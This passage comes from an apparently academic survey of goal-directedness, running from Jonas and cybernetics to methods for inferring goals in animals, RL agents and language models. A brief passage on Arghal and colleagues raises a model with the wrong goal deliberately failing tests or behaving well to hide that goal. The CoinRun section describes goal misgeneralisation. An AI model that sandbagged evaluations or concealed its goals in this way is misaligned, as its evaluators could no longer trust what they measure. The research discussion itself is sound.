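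This clears Jonas of a simple mistake, but it also means that metabolism does not prove that an organism has any concern. He needs other arguments for extending concern from people to all organisms. One is that nobody can argue against the existence of purposes without having a purpose, which is close to his charge that the cybernetician exempts himself. The argument has no force against a cybernetician who counts his own purposes as feedback processes.

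Jonas also argues from evolution. Humans descend from simpler organisms by small steps, so he finds it unbelievable that purpose and inner life appeared all at once in human beings. He concludes that both began with life itself and that even a single cell has them to a very small degree.

This is persuasive about apes and dogs, which share much of their anatomy and behaviour with people, but much less so about bacteria. Small steps can produce something that was wholly absent at the start, as when birds evolved from animals that could not fly at all. The small steps also extend back past the first cell, which arose from chemistry. Hverven and Netland note that Jonas sometimes allowed matter a "genuine potency" for becoming alive, and even a tendency towards freedom. If he uses gradual change to extend concern all the way down, he has trouble keeping it out of lifeless matter, but if he lets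 concern begin somewhere, he needs a reason for choosing the first cell over, say, the first nervous system.

Hverven and Netland criticise Jonas for judging how purposive other organisms are by how closely they resemble humans. By that measure, an octopus would have less purpose than a mouse just because it is less like us.

### The candle flame

A candle flame is a problem for the other side of the dilemma, where concern is nothing more than keeping oneself going. Its heat melts the wax, which rises through the wick, turns to vapour and burns, supplying the heat that melts more wax. The flame takes in fuel and oxygen and gives off waste. It keeps roughly the same shape while all its matter changes. It exists only while it burns, and a draught can put it out. If Jonas were right to exempt DNA and nerve cells from turnover, a flame would be a better case of constant turnover than an animal,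 because a flame has no fixed parts.

The flame therefore satisfies Jonas's premises, but almost nobody would accept the conclusion that it is concerned to exist. The engine comparison does not exclude the flame either, since the fuel turns into the flame.

Jonas could reply by comparing what the flame and the rabbit produce in themselves. The flame produces heat, which keeps it burning, whereas the rabbit produces many different parts that depend on one another, such as the heart and lungs in Sachs's example. It would be weaker to reply that someone else made the wick and wax on which the flame depends, because the rabbit did not make the grass it depends on either.

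A flame and an animal also respond differently when supplies run short. A flame with little wax left burns what there is, shrinks and goes out, whereas a hungry animal looks for food elsewhere, draws on its fat and may slow its metabolism. The philosopher Gilbert Simondon, whose work Nahas compares with Jonas's, similarly contrasted organisms with a crystal growing in a supersaturated solution, one that holds more dissolved material than it can stably keep. The crystal uses up the conditions for its growth and stops when they are gone, while an organism keeps itself in a state from which it can go on developing. Nahas connects this with what Mark Bickhard calls recursive self-maintenance, in which a system maintains its own ability to maintain itself.

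In 2017 Di Paolo and two co-authors left open whether candle flames and tornadoes count as individuals that maintain themselves. According to Hverven and Netland, they found no sign that such things adjust how they interact with their surroundings in order to adapt. This seems to be the best answer to the example of the flame, but it brings Jonas's position somewhat closer to that of his opponents. An organism must now regulate itself as well as constantly replace its matter, and regulation was the subject the cyberneticians said most about.

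### Ashby's homeostat

By the time Jonas gave his talk in 1953, two British researchers had built machines that did more than steer towards a target. One was W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist. Peter Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes the theory Ashby published in 1940. An animal has to keep certain quantities, such as its body temperature, within limits, and Ashby called these "essential variables". He proposed that a machine could do the same by trial and error. Whenever one of its essential variables left its range, the machine would change its other settings at random until the variable came back.

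In the heated room, the temperature swung more widely at each step when k was 2.5. Suppose the controller can also change k at random whenever the temperature leaves the range from 10 to 30 °C, and the room has just dropped to 11 °C.

| Temperature (°C) | Within 10–30? | k used for the next correction |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Yes | 2.5 |
| 33.5 | No | 2 (new value drawn at random) |
| 6.5 | No | 0.8 (new value drawn at random) |
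| 17.3 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 19.5 | Yes | 0.8 |

The controller stops changing k at 0.8 because the temperature has stopped leaving the range, not because it represents 0.8 as a good value. Unlike an ordinary thermostat, it also adjusts how it corrects the temperature, so it can recover from some faults that its builder did not foresee.

Ashby built the homeostat in 1947, by Asaro's dating, to demonstrate the principle. Its four units passed electrical currents to one another. When someone disturbed it, it searched for a pattern of currents in which the whole set would be stable again.

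The homeostat has no needs in Jonas's sense. A mammal's temperature is essential to it because the mammal dies if it becomes much too hot or cold. Nothing comparable happens to the homeostat when a current leaves its range. If Ashby had disconnected the part that searched for new settings, the currents might have swung about, but the machine would have been as sound as before. Its variables were essential only because Ashby chose to treat them so. Nahas records that Ashby also compared an organism's variables to the dial readings that a ship's crew has to keep within limits. The comparison helps Jonas more than Ashby, because the readings matter to the crew, who may drown if those limits are passed.

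A builder could design the homeostat so that its wires burned out whenever the current became too strong. It would then protect itself from destruction by controlling the current. Jonas could still distinguish avoiding destruction from depending on constant activity to exist. Someone can switch this homeostat off and leave it in a cupboard, where it is safer than when it is running, whereas a rabbit has no equally safe way to stop its activity.

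### Walter's tortoises

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter's machines are a harder case for Jonas. Between 1948 and 1949 Walter built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. As Asaro describes them, each had a light sensor and wandered until its batteries ran low. It then switched to seeking light and moved towards a bright lamp over its hutch, where it recharged through contacts in its wheels before wandering off again. Amelia Davenport, introducing Walter's essay *The Development and Significance of Cybernetics*, adds that he gave later models circuits that let them learn associations, as Pavlov's dogs had. Asaro considers the original device theoretically trivial.

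The robot tortoise matters to Jonas's argument because the lamp over its hutch attracts it when its batteries are low and not when they are full, just as a rabbit attracts a fox when the fox is hungry. The tortoise therefore has more than a receptor, an effector and a connection between them. It also has an internal state that determines when the lamp becomes a goal, which is the role Jonas had given to emotion. He can still say that the tortoise feels nothing, but he cannot say that a feedback machine must lack anything that directs behaviour as hunger does.

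Walter did not think a machine had to feel anything to have a purpose. In his essay he wrote that cybernetics had let teleology back into biology "in a more reputable guise as a specification of dynamic stability". He accepted questions about a mechanism's purpose if someone could show that it had a "reflexive component", meaning feedback. The tortoise passes this test, and so does the water closet, which Walter used as an example.

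Walter's tortoise has no need in Jonas's sense, because it depends on recharging to run but not to exist. If it fails to reach its hutch, it stops on the carpet. Walter could carry it to the charger, and the next day it would set off again, undamaged. The electricity drives its motors without becoming part of them, as fuel drives an engine. Di Paolo writes more generally of a goal-seeking machine that "its purposes are derived and do not feed back into its constitution".

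Jonas says that an organism is not the same thing as its matter, because it is a form that persists through activity. A defender of the tortoise could argue that it is likewise a pattern of wandering and recharging, which really does end when the batteries are flat. Jonas has a good reply. A rabbit's activity produces the body that carries it out, and when the activity stops the body decays, whereas the tortoise's wandering produces none of its wheels or wires. This real difference explains why a rabbit has more to lose, but not why having something to lose should amount to minding the loss.

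### Self-production and regulation

Later thinkers who sympathised with Jonas tried to describe the rabbit's side of this difference more exactly. They used the concept of autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in 1972. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce the components on which the processes depend. A cell's membrane, for example, holds together the chemical reactions that build it. The concept owed something to cybernetics. Asaro lists Maturana, Varela and Ashby among the researchers and visitors at the Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois, one of the movement's main centres.

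Maturana and Varela's original theory of autopoiesis explicitly rejected teleology. Varela later changed his mind, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber published *Life after Kant*, which joined the theory to Jonas's account of metabolism. As Hverven and Netland describe the joint view, an organism is the purpose of its own production, because its parts produce one another and the whole. In producing itself, the organism also acquires a concerned "point of view", from which some things around it matter. For example, sugar, which is just a molecule to a chemist, is food to a bacterium that lives on it.

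Weber and Varela's version excludes the machines of the 1940s for a clearer reason than Jonas gave. It probably also excludes the flame, because a flame does not make parts that make one another. But their inference from self-production to concern is no more secure than Jonas's. Hverven and Netland observe that Weber and Varela still appeal to our experience of purpose in ourselves to recognise it in other living things.

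Di Paolo identified a different gap in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). A system either produces itself or does not, so self-production alone distinguishes only survival from death. It cannot account for an organism that is alive but ill, tired or in danger. Di Paolo argued that an organism must also be adaptive, regulating its states and its interactions with its surroundings according to whether they move it towards or away from the limit of survival.

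Suppose a bacterium dies when its energy store reaches zero. One bacterium has 6 units and is losing 2 an hour, so it has three hours to live. Another has only 3 units but is gaining 1 an hour. Both are producing themselves, and to that extent they are equally well off. An adaptive bacterium also responds to the trend, swimming off in a new direction when its store is falling and carrying on when it is rising. Its present course can therefore be bad while it is still alive, and an account of need has to allow for that.

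This kind of regulation resembles the homeostat's, except that the homeostat started its search only after a variable had left its range. An organism has to react before it crosses the limit of survival, because crossing it means death. Di Paolo's account thus keeps the cyberneticians' idea of regulation and takes from Jonas the idea that an organism regulates its own continued production.

The combination is better than either half because it gives a reason to treat a bacterium differently from both a flame and a homeostat. Biologists can also test for it by watching how a cell responds as its reserves fall. But a critic can accept that a bacterium regulates its own survival and still ask why survival should matter to the bacterium. Di Paolo held that adaptivity supplies what was missing from Jonas's step to concern, but Hverven and Netland mention Nathaniel Barrett, who argued in 2017 that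 a satisfactory account of subjectivity needs more.

Some purposes, however, do not serve survival. A worker honeybee that stings a bear to defend the nest usually dies as a result. If its stinging has a goal, that goal does not come in any simple way from a concern for its own survival. In his review, Di Paolo asks whether sex and the care of offspring derive from metabolism, and he says that Jonas gives no answer. Di Paolo also leaves open whether a machine without a metabolism could have values of its own, since that depends on where values other than survival come from.

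## Whether behaviour alone can show which goal a system has

A bee that stings a bear may be defending the nest, the queen or the honey, and the sting looks the same in each case. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener required that people be able to recognise a purpose from the act, so an observer has to tell which purpose the bee has, as well as that it has one. Goal ascription means explaining or predicting what a system does by saying that it has a certain goal. Philosophers and, later, computer scientists have disagreed about whether behaviour provides enough information to ascribe a goal.

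### The cat at the mousehole

Israel Scheffler sharpened the problem in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) and his book *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and nothing comes out. Most people would say it is trying to catch a mouse. But the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, and its crouching is consistent with either goal. According to Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

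The difficulty remains even when the behaviour succeeds. If a mouse appears and the cat eats it, the cat has caught a mouse, filled its stomach, left one fewer mouse in the house and moved a metre from where it sat. The same behaviour led to all four results, and nothing in that one episode shows which was the cat's goal.

The empty mousehole resembles Taylor's case of the missing goal-object, since no signal from a mouse can be guiding the cat. Scheffler adds that even if no signal is required, the observer still has to say which absent thing the cat is seeking. In *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, Wimsatt (1970) observes that Taylor and Scheffler mainly criticised "black box" assumptions and the choice of the word "teleological". A black box is a system studied only through its inputs and outputs. A cybernetician could therefore answer them by examining the system's internal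 mechanism, but several philosophers first tried to draw more information about goals from behaviour.

### One outcome by many routes

Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 looked for goals in patterns of behaviour over many occasions. On their approach, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to it. In Tugby's summary, behaviour is plastic if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths, and persistent if the system compensates for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise have prevented the outcome.

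A falcon's hunting meets both conditions of this definition. The falcon makes its way to the prey from anywhere in a field, and it changes course if the prey runs or a tree is in the way. Taylor's clock, which breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, meets neither condition, because it would have stopped at a different reading if someone had set it differently. The definition also avoids the words "may be interpreted", since anyone can check how many starting positions lead to the prey.

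The biologist Daniel McShea, on Duke University's *Teleology* page, suggests that such different systems share these two features because each moves inside a larger field that directs it, as a torpedo moves inside the sound from a ship. The field is present wherever the torpedo starts or strays, so it can always direct the torpedo back. This explanation works well for torpedoes, but a cat at an empty hole has no mouse to produce a field around it. McShea proposes that wants are themselves directing fields in the brain, though he admits that he is speculating.

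The main trouble with plasticity and persistence as criteria for having a goal is that they require success. Lowell Nissen called such accounts "trial and success" theories, because an observer has to see a system reach an outcome several times before he can name its goal. On these accounts, a kitten that has never caught anything has no goal when it stalks a bird. The machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues describe, which overshoots its target light by more each time, would have no goal either.

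The obvious repair, identifying a system's goal by what it would do, easily fails. On this view, the cat's goal is a mouse if, were a mouse to appear, the cat would catch it and would adjust to its dodging. Tugby supposes that the cat's owner would put down salmon the moment the mouse appeared, and the cat would turn to the salmon. The cat would then not catch the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. Nissen had a similar case of a man who wants to unlock a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock.

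The definition could also require the cat to keep its present psychological and physical properties long enough that salmon cannot distract it. But then the definition depends on the cat's psychology, which the approach was meant to avoid. The definition also fails for a bird of prey that always strikes slightly off target and only wounds its prey. The bird's actual and hypothetical behaviour fits the goal of wounding, but the bird is trying to kill. Adding "unless there is an obstacle" makes the definition empty if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome.

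These cases defeat a definition, but a naturalist may not need one. Most cats without salmon would go for the mouse, which is decent evidence that they want it. The bowl of cream is a more serious problem because it affects the evidence as well. The cat really would go for the cream, so by the repaired test it has both goals. Tugby suggests that being goal-directed is a real power of a system, which explains what the system would do but is not simply the fact that it would do it. That may be right, but it gives the observer no new way to tell whether the cat's goal is the mouse or the cream.

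### Behaviour that occurs because of what it brings about

Larry Wright proposed in 1972 that behaviour is directed to an outcome if it tends to bring the outcome about and occurs because it tends to do so. On this account, the fact that crouching at a mousehole is a poor way to get cream counts against cream being the goal of that behaviour. In *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, Simon (1976) says that most writers tried to replace goals with non-teleological terms, and names Wright and Charles Taylor as notable exceptions.

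A cat crouches at a mousehole because crouching there has produced mice, not cream, for it or its ancestors. Wright can therefore say that the cat is waiting for a mouse even when no mouse comes, and the salmon makes no difference. This answers Scheffler better than plasticity and persistence do.

But an observer cannot tell why the cat crouches just by watching it crouch. He also has to know how it came to behave in this way. The knights remain a problem too, since the Grail does not exist and riding out therefore does not tend to produce it. Wright could say that searching tends to produce lost things in general, but then it is no longer clear why the knights' goal is the Grail in particular.

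History also cannot separate outcomes that have always occurred together. If every animal that came out of the hole was both a mouse and the only small moving thing in the room, then crouching succeeded equally often at catching mice and at catching small moving things, so both outcomes meet Wright's condition. To separate them, someone has to test a case where only one is possible, for example by rolling a ball of wool out of the hole.

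### Disturbing a thermostat

William Powers made such interference the basis of his method. He argued in 1978 that control systems control what they sense, and that many effects of their behaviour are, for the system, "irrelevant side effects". For example, a thermostat that warms a room also burns oil, dries the air and makes the pipes knock. In his test, the experimenter guesses which quantity the system controls, disturbs it, and checks whether it changes much less than it would if nothing opposed the disturbance.

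The size of the opposition depends on the loop gain, which Powers writes as UV. U is how much the system's output changes for each unit of change in its input, and V is how much that output then changes the input. If UV is negative, the system opposes the disturbance, and

remaining change = change without opposition / (1 − UV).

In Powers's experiments, people used a stick to hold a bar of light steady on a screen, and the typical minimum loop gain was about −30. At that gain, 1/31 of a disturbance, or about 3 per cent, remains. The table applies his test to a thermostat with the same loop gain and a set point of 20 °C, using invented temperatures and humidities.

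| Disturbance | Quantity watched | Change without opposition | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | Room temperature | −6.2 °C | −0.2 °C |
| Run a humidifier | Humidity | +10 points | +10 points |
| Hold a cold pack to the thermometer | Temperature at the thermometer | −6.2 °C | −0.2 °C |
| Hold a cold pack to the thermometer | Temperature in the rest of the room | None | +6 °C |

The tests with the window and the humidifier suggest that the thermostat controls temperature and not humidity. The test with the cold pack shows that it controls the temperature at its thermometer rather than that of the whole room, because the furnace heats the room to 26 °C to keep the thermometer near 20. The householder cares about the rest of the room, but the test identifies the controlled quantity without referring to what he wants. This is a good reply to Taylor's objection about naming a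 machine's goal.

Powers applies the same reasoning to a rat that gets one pellet of food for every n presses of a lever. If the rat controls its rate of eating, free pellets are a disturbance, and it should press

presses per minute = n × (preferred pellets per minute − free pellets per minute).

A rat that must press a lever ten times for each pellet, and prefers six pellets a minute, presses 60 times a minute. Two free pellets a minute should reduce this to 40 presses, and six should stop it. Powers reports that rats do stop when free food arrives at the rate they had been earning. If a rat's goal had been to press the lever, free food would not have changed how often it pressed.

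The test has two limits. First, it can distinguish two quantities only if someone thinks to disturb one without the other. The temperature at the thermometer and the bending of a metal strip inside it always change together until somebody opens the casing and pushes the strip. Second, the cat is a harder case because there is no mouse whose distance from it one could disturb. If one pushed the cat away from the hole, it would come back, so by this test it controls its distance from the hole. But keeping that distance is surely only a means to something else.

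Powers has an answer to the problem of the missing goal-object. He equates purpose with what he calls the reference signal, the state that the system tries to make its input match, and this signal is inside the organism. But an observer has to infer the reference signal from which inputs the system defends, and the cat at the hole is not yet defending any input that involves a mouse.

### Changing what an action does

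One can separate means from ends by changing what results an action has. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It steps left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The probability that the cheese is on the right is 0.9. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and stepping left with a probability of 0.30. The table also shows what happens if someone moves the cheese, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides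 the wrong way.

| Chance of ending on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it steps right | Cheese if it steps left | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse with a fixed habit of stepping right behaves just like a cheese-seeking mouse in the first row. They behave differently in the second and third rows, if the cheese-seeking mouse has had enough trials to learn about the change.

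A further experiment shows whether the mouse wants to be on the right for its own sake. The experimenter gives it cheese equally often wherever it stands, and then changes the ice. A mouse that wanted only cheese now has no reason to adapt its steps to the ice. If it still adapts, its position matters to it apart from the cheese. Someone could test Scheffler's cat in a similar way, by letting it learn that mice no longer come out of the hole while cream appears in the kitchen as before. If the cat stops crouching at the hole, its crouching depended on mice.

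This brings Kenton and colleagues close to Taylor, who required a belief that the behaviour will bring about a certain result. A system that adapts when its actions have different results behaves as if it had such a belief. The thermostat with a cooling unit in place of a heater fails this test, as it failed Taylor's. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and changes so as to earn more of them, in the same way. They count the training process as an agent but usually not the finished program, because it generally cannot adapt to a change in what its actions do.

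An unchanged response is ambiguous. A mouse that keeps stepping right may not care about cheese, or it may not have noticed that the cheese has moved. Kenton and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can respond to each change and always chooses what serves its goal best. Their proof that the method finds the right goals depends on these assumptions. Real animals forget, and people often choose badly, so an experimenter who applies the test to them must already have some idea of what they believe.

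### Scoring a goal against chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replaced the yes-or-no answer with a numerical score. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. The score measures how much better the system's behaviour can be predicted from a goal than by chance.

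A goal has to yield predictions before anyone can score it. MacDermott and colleagues give each result a utility U, a number for how well it serves the goal, and assume that the system favours actions with higher utility but is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, the predicted probability of action a is

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / sum of exp(β × U) over all the available actions.

The number β expresses how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. With n possible actions, the score is

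score = average of [ln P(action taken) − ln(1/n)], with β set to make this as large as possible.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. U is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction also gives the cheese an 80 per cent chance, which happens when β = ln 2. The average of ln P is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19.

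| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row looks odd, but a mouse that always avoids cheese is also unlikely to do so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure partly answers Taylor's complaint that any process fits the cybernetic definition. If a goal could be "doing exactly what the system did", every system with fixed behaviour would get the highest possible score. They therefore let the experimenter score goals that concern only the state of the system's surroundings, not its own actions. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us little. Somebody still has to choose which states to consider, so a low score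 may mean only that nobody thought of the right goal.

One of their experiments encountered Scheffler's difficulty. A simulated agent crossed a 4-by-10 grid beside a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew it towards the edge. The experimenters widened the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two sides, and each time computed the best way to act. The score for the true goal fell as the goal became easier to reach. But the agent always headed for the nearest of the goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better. A search over other possible goals therefore still found a high score, but the best-scoring goal was not the one the experimenters had given the agent.

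MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score cannot reliably separate means from ends. If actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier state, they score at least as high for the earlier state as for the outcome. For example, a cat that must be at the hole to catch the mouse would score at least as high for being at the hole as for catching the mouse. Kenton's method can separate the means from the end by breaking the link between them, whereas this score only measures behaviour while the link is in place.

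### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment with a video game shows how two goals can remain indistinguishable throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, includes a study of CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level towards a coin. Langosco's team trained a program by rewarding it for reaching the coin, which was at the far right-hand end of every training level. The program became good at the game, and anyone watching would have said that its goal was to get the coin.

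The experimenters then put the coin elsewhere. The program often ran past it to the end of the level, where the coin used to be. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so it was competently doing something other than collecting the coin.

During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" predicted the same moves, so they would have received the same score. Plasticity and persistence could not distinguish them, because the program reached both the coin and the end from many positions and past many obstacles. Both goals also met Wright's condition, since running right had brought the program to the coin and the end together. Only a new level with the coin somewhere other than the end could distinguish the two goals.

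Suppose the new level has a fork, with the coin on the left and the end on the right, and the program goes right nine times out of ten. The goals of reaching the end and getting the coin now both score 0.37, since the original measure gives the same credit for avoiding something as for seeking it. With the negative sign that MacDermott and colleagues suggest, the coin scores −0.37, well below the end's score.

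The experiment is strong evidence that the coin is not the program's goal, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative. The program might be heading for the final wall or just running to the right. Testing it on another level could distinguish between these possibilities. Behaviour can rule out goals one by one, but only in situations that somebody has thought to set up.

### Language models that stop measuring

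Many recent systems receive their goal in words, so one can ask how fully they pursue it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate this from how capable the systems are. A patient with purpose tremor fails to drink although he is trying, and a low score on a task may likewise show only that a model is not able to do it. They define

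goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Everitt and colleagues gave eight models a set of simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. It could measure the blocks, but each reading had a typical error of about 10 per cent of the height, so it needed to measure each block several times. The researchers also tested how well each model estimated the height of a single block when that was its only task, and used the result to calculate how tall its towers should have been. A model would score (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67, if random towers averaged 15 cm, its own towers averaged 17 cm and full use of its abilities would have given 18 cm.

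The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random errors and distracting passages from Wikipedia, and to do all of this without knowing the heights beforehand. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a note that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but it measured each block once and built a poor pair of towers.

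Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and broadly so when Everitt and colleagues measured how far a model would go in rebuilding a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance a little, and telling it that its answer did not matter made its performance worse. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the results are little evidence of how hard current models try, but the method does not depend on which models are tested.

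The method has a more basic limit, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have also trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing the assigned goal weakly or pursuing brevity very well. This is Scheffler's problem of multiple goals again, and we cannot tell which description is right from a score for only one of the goals.

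### Looking inside for the goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behaviour has to be combined with evidence from inside the model. They cite Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), who hold that purely behavioural measures falter under uncertainty, when goals are coarse or underspecified, and when several agents interact. They also cite Bellot and colleagues (2025), who prove that the more a system's internal model of the world differs from reality, the less an observer can learn about its goals from behaviour. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with the wrong goal might behave well, or deliberately fail a test, because doing so served that goal. In that case, more observation of the same kind would not reveal the goal.

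They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI whose internal workings are open to inspection. It saw a map of a maze as text and moved one square at a time to a goal square. They ran it ten times in each of 300 mazes, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3 per cent in the smallest mazes to 78.7 per cent in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model responded to the layout rather than just favouring certain directions.

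Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, so that the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Removing the door is close to the kind of experiment Kenton and colleagues describe, because it changes what fetching the key achieves. The drop from 100 to 17 per cent is good evidence that the model fetched the key mainly as a means of opening the door. In a further maze with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. The results fit either a weak second goal or a habit.

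They trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity and show where the model represented the goal. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. Even in the largest mazes, it placed the goal on average less than two steps from its true position. A model that represents the maze wrongly can make a wrong move while still pursuing the goal, just as a knight with a wrong map can search the wrong valley while still seeking the Grail. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves were right in the maze as the model represented it.

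Looking at a model's internal representations handles the problem of the missing goal-object better than any of the behavioural tests, since a model could in principle represent a goal square where there is none and head for it. This approach also revives some philosophers' older proposal that a system's goal is whatever goal it represents internally. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems can hardly have such representations. The objection is fair for thermostats, but less so for a model from which one can read a rough map.

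The 57.9 per cent figure calls for some caution, because an inaccurate map will sometimes match a wrong move by chance, and overall the real maze accounted for the model's moves better than the map the probe recovered. When Arghal and colleagues allowed for several likely positions of the model and the goal, the recovered maps accounted for the moves better than the real maze did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

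A more basic problem is that a map is at most a belief, and Taylor's account also requires a desire. The experimenters labelled one kind of square "goal" and trained the probe to find it, just as they trained it to find walls. Representing where the goal square is doesn't show that the model wants to get there, just as representing a wall doesn't show that it wants to hit one. The evidence for the desire is still that the model moves towards the square when someone tells it to.

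An experimenter could test whether the map inside the model guides its behaviour by changing the map and watching where the model goes. If moving the goal to the left on the map made the model turn left, that would be much stronger evidence that the map guides it. In a preliminary attempt, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing so much may amount to showing the model a different maze, so the result does not establish that the map the probe reads steers the model.

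## Whether a designed system can have goals of its own

An observer who knows which goal a system pursues can still ask whose goal it is. Jonas held that a goal people build into a machine remains theirs, and that the machine only serves it. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that the same reasoning would make people's purposes derivative too, because natural selection built people. The disagreement matters more now that developers train AI systems instead of specifying each step, since a trained system may pursue a goal that nobody chose.

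### The sleeper's robot

Dennett's essay is about intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a thought, a word or a signal is about something. Many philosophers hold that an encyclopedia has only derived intentionality, because its entries are about whales or Napoleon only through the people who write and read them. A person's thoughts, they say, don't depend on anyone else to be about something. This distinction resembles Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one, and Dennett's examples concern purposes as much as meanings.

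One example is a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters and then shipped to Panama, whose quarter-balboa coins of 1966 to 1984 came from the same metal stock and have the same size and weight. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake. In Panama, once a drinks company has chosen the machine to collect quarter-balboas, accepting one is correct and accepting an American quarter is the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Jonas could readily agree that the owners' purposes decide what counts as an error here.

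Dennett's second machine is harder for him. Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century arranges to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for four hundred years, and the sleeper cannot rely on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation could not move out of the way if somebody decided to build a motorway through it, so the sleeper has the capsule put inside a giant robot that can find new sources of energy and move away from danger.

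The sleeper cannot give orders, so the robot has to make its own plans as circumstances change. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for fuel and water and work out when an alliance is worthwhile. It might spend thirty years helping to build a dam because the dam will eventually supply electricity, although the sleeper never thought of a dam. Dennett adds that some of these projects may be mistakes. Another robot might even persuade it to put a different mission before the sleeper's survival.

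Anyone who thinks that artefacts can only serve their makers' purposes has to say that this robot has no purposes of its own, however elaborate its plans. Dennett compares the robot with human beings, drawing on the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of bodies as survival machines for genes. Genes cannot look for food or run from a lion, so brains do the planning, and people form projects that do nothing for their genes, as when a couple decides not to have children. If the robot's plans are only borrowed from the sleeper, Dennett argues, then ours are borrowed in the same way. He concludes that our purposes are real but derive from natural selection.

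Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, recalled being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed this suggestion as too radical, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial. He was right about the biology, but biologists can agree that selection produced human beings without agreeing that it gave them purposes the way the sleeper gave the robot one.

### Selection wants nothing

Jonas's best reply starts from that difference. The sleeper wants to wake up in 2401, and the naval commander wants the ship sunk, but natural selection has no wants. Foxes get hungry because foxes that did left more offspring than foxes that did not. The torpedo's purpose comes from the navy, but no one designed the fox, so its hunting cannot be serving a designer's purpose.

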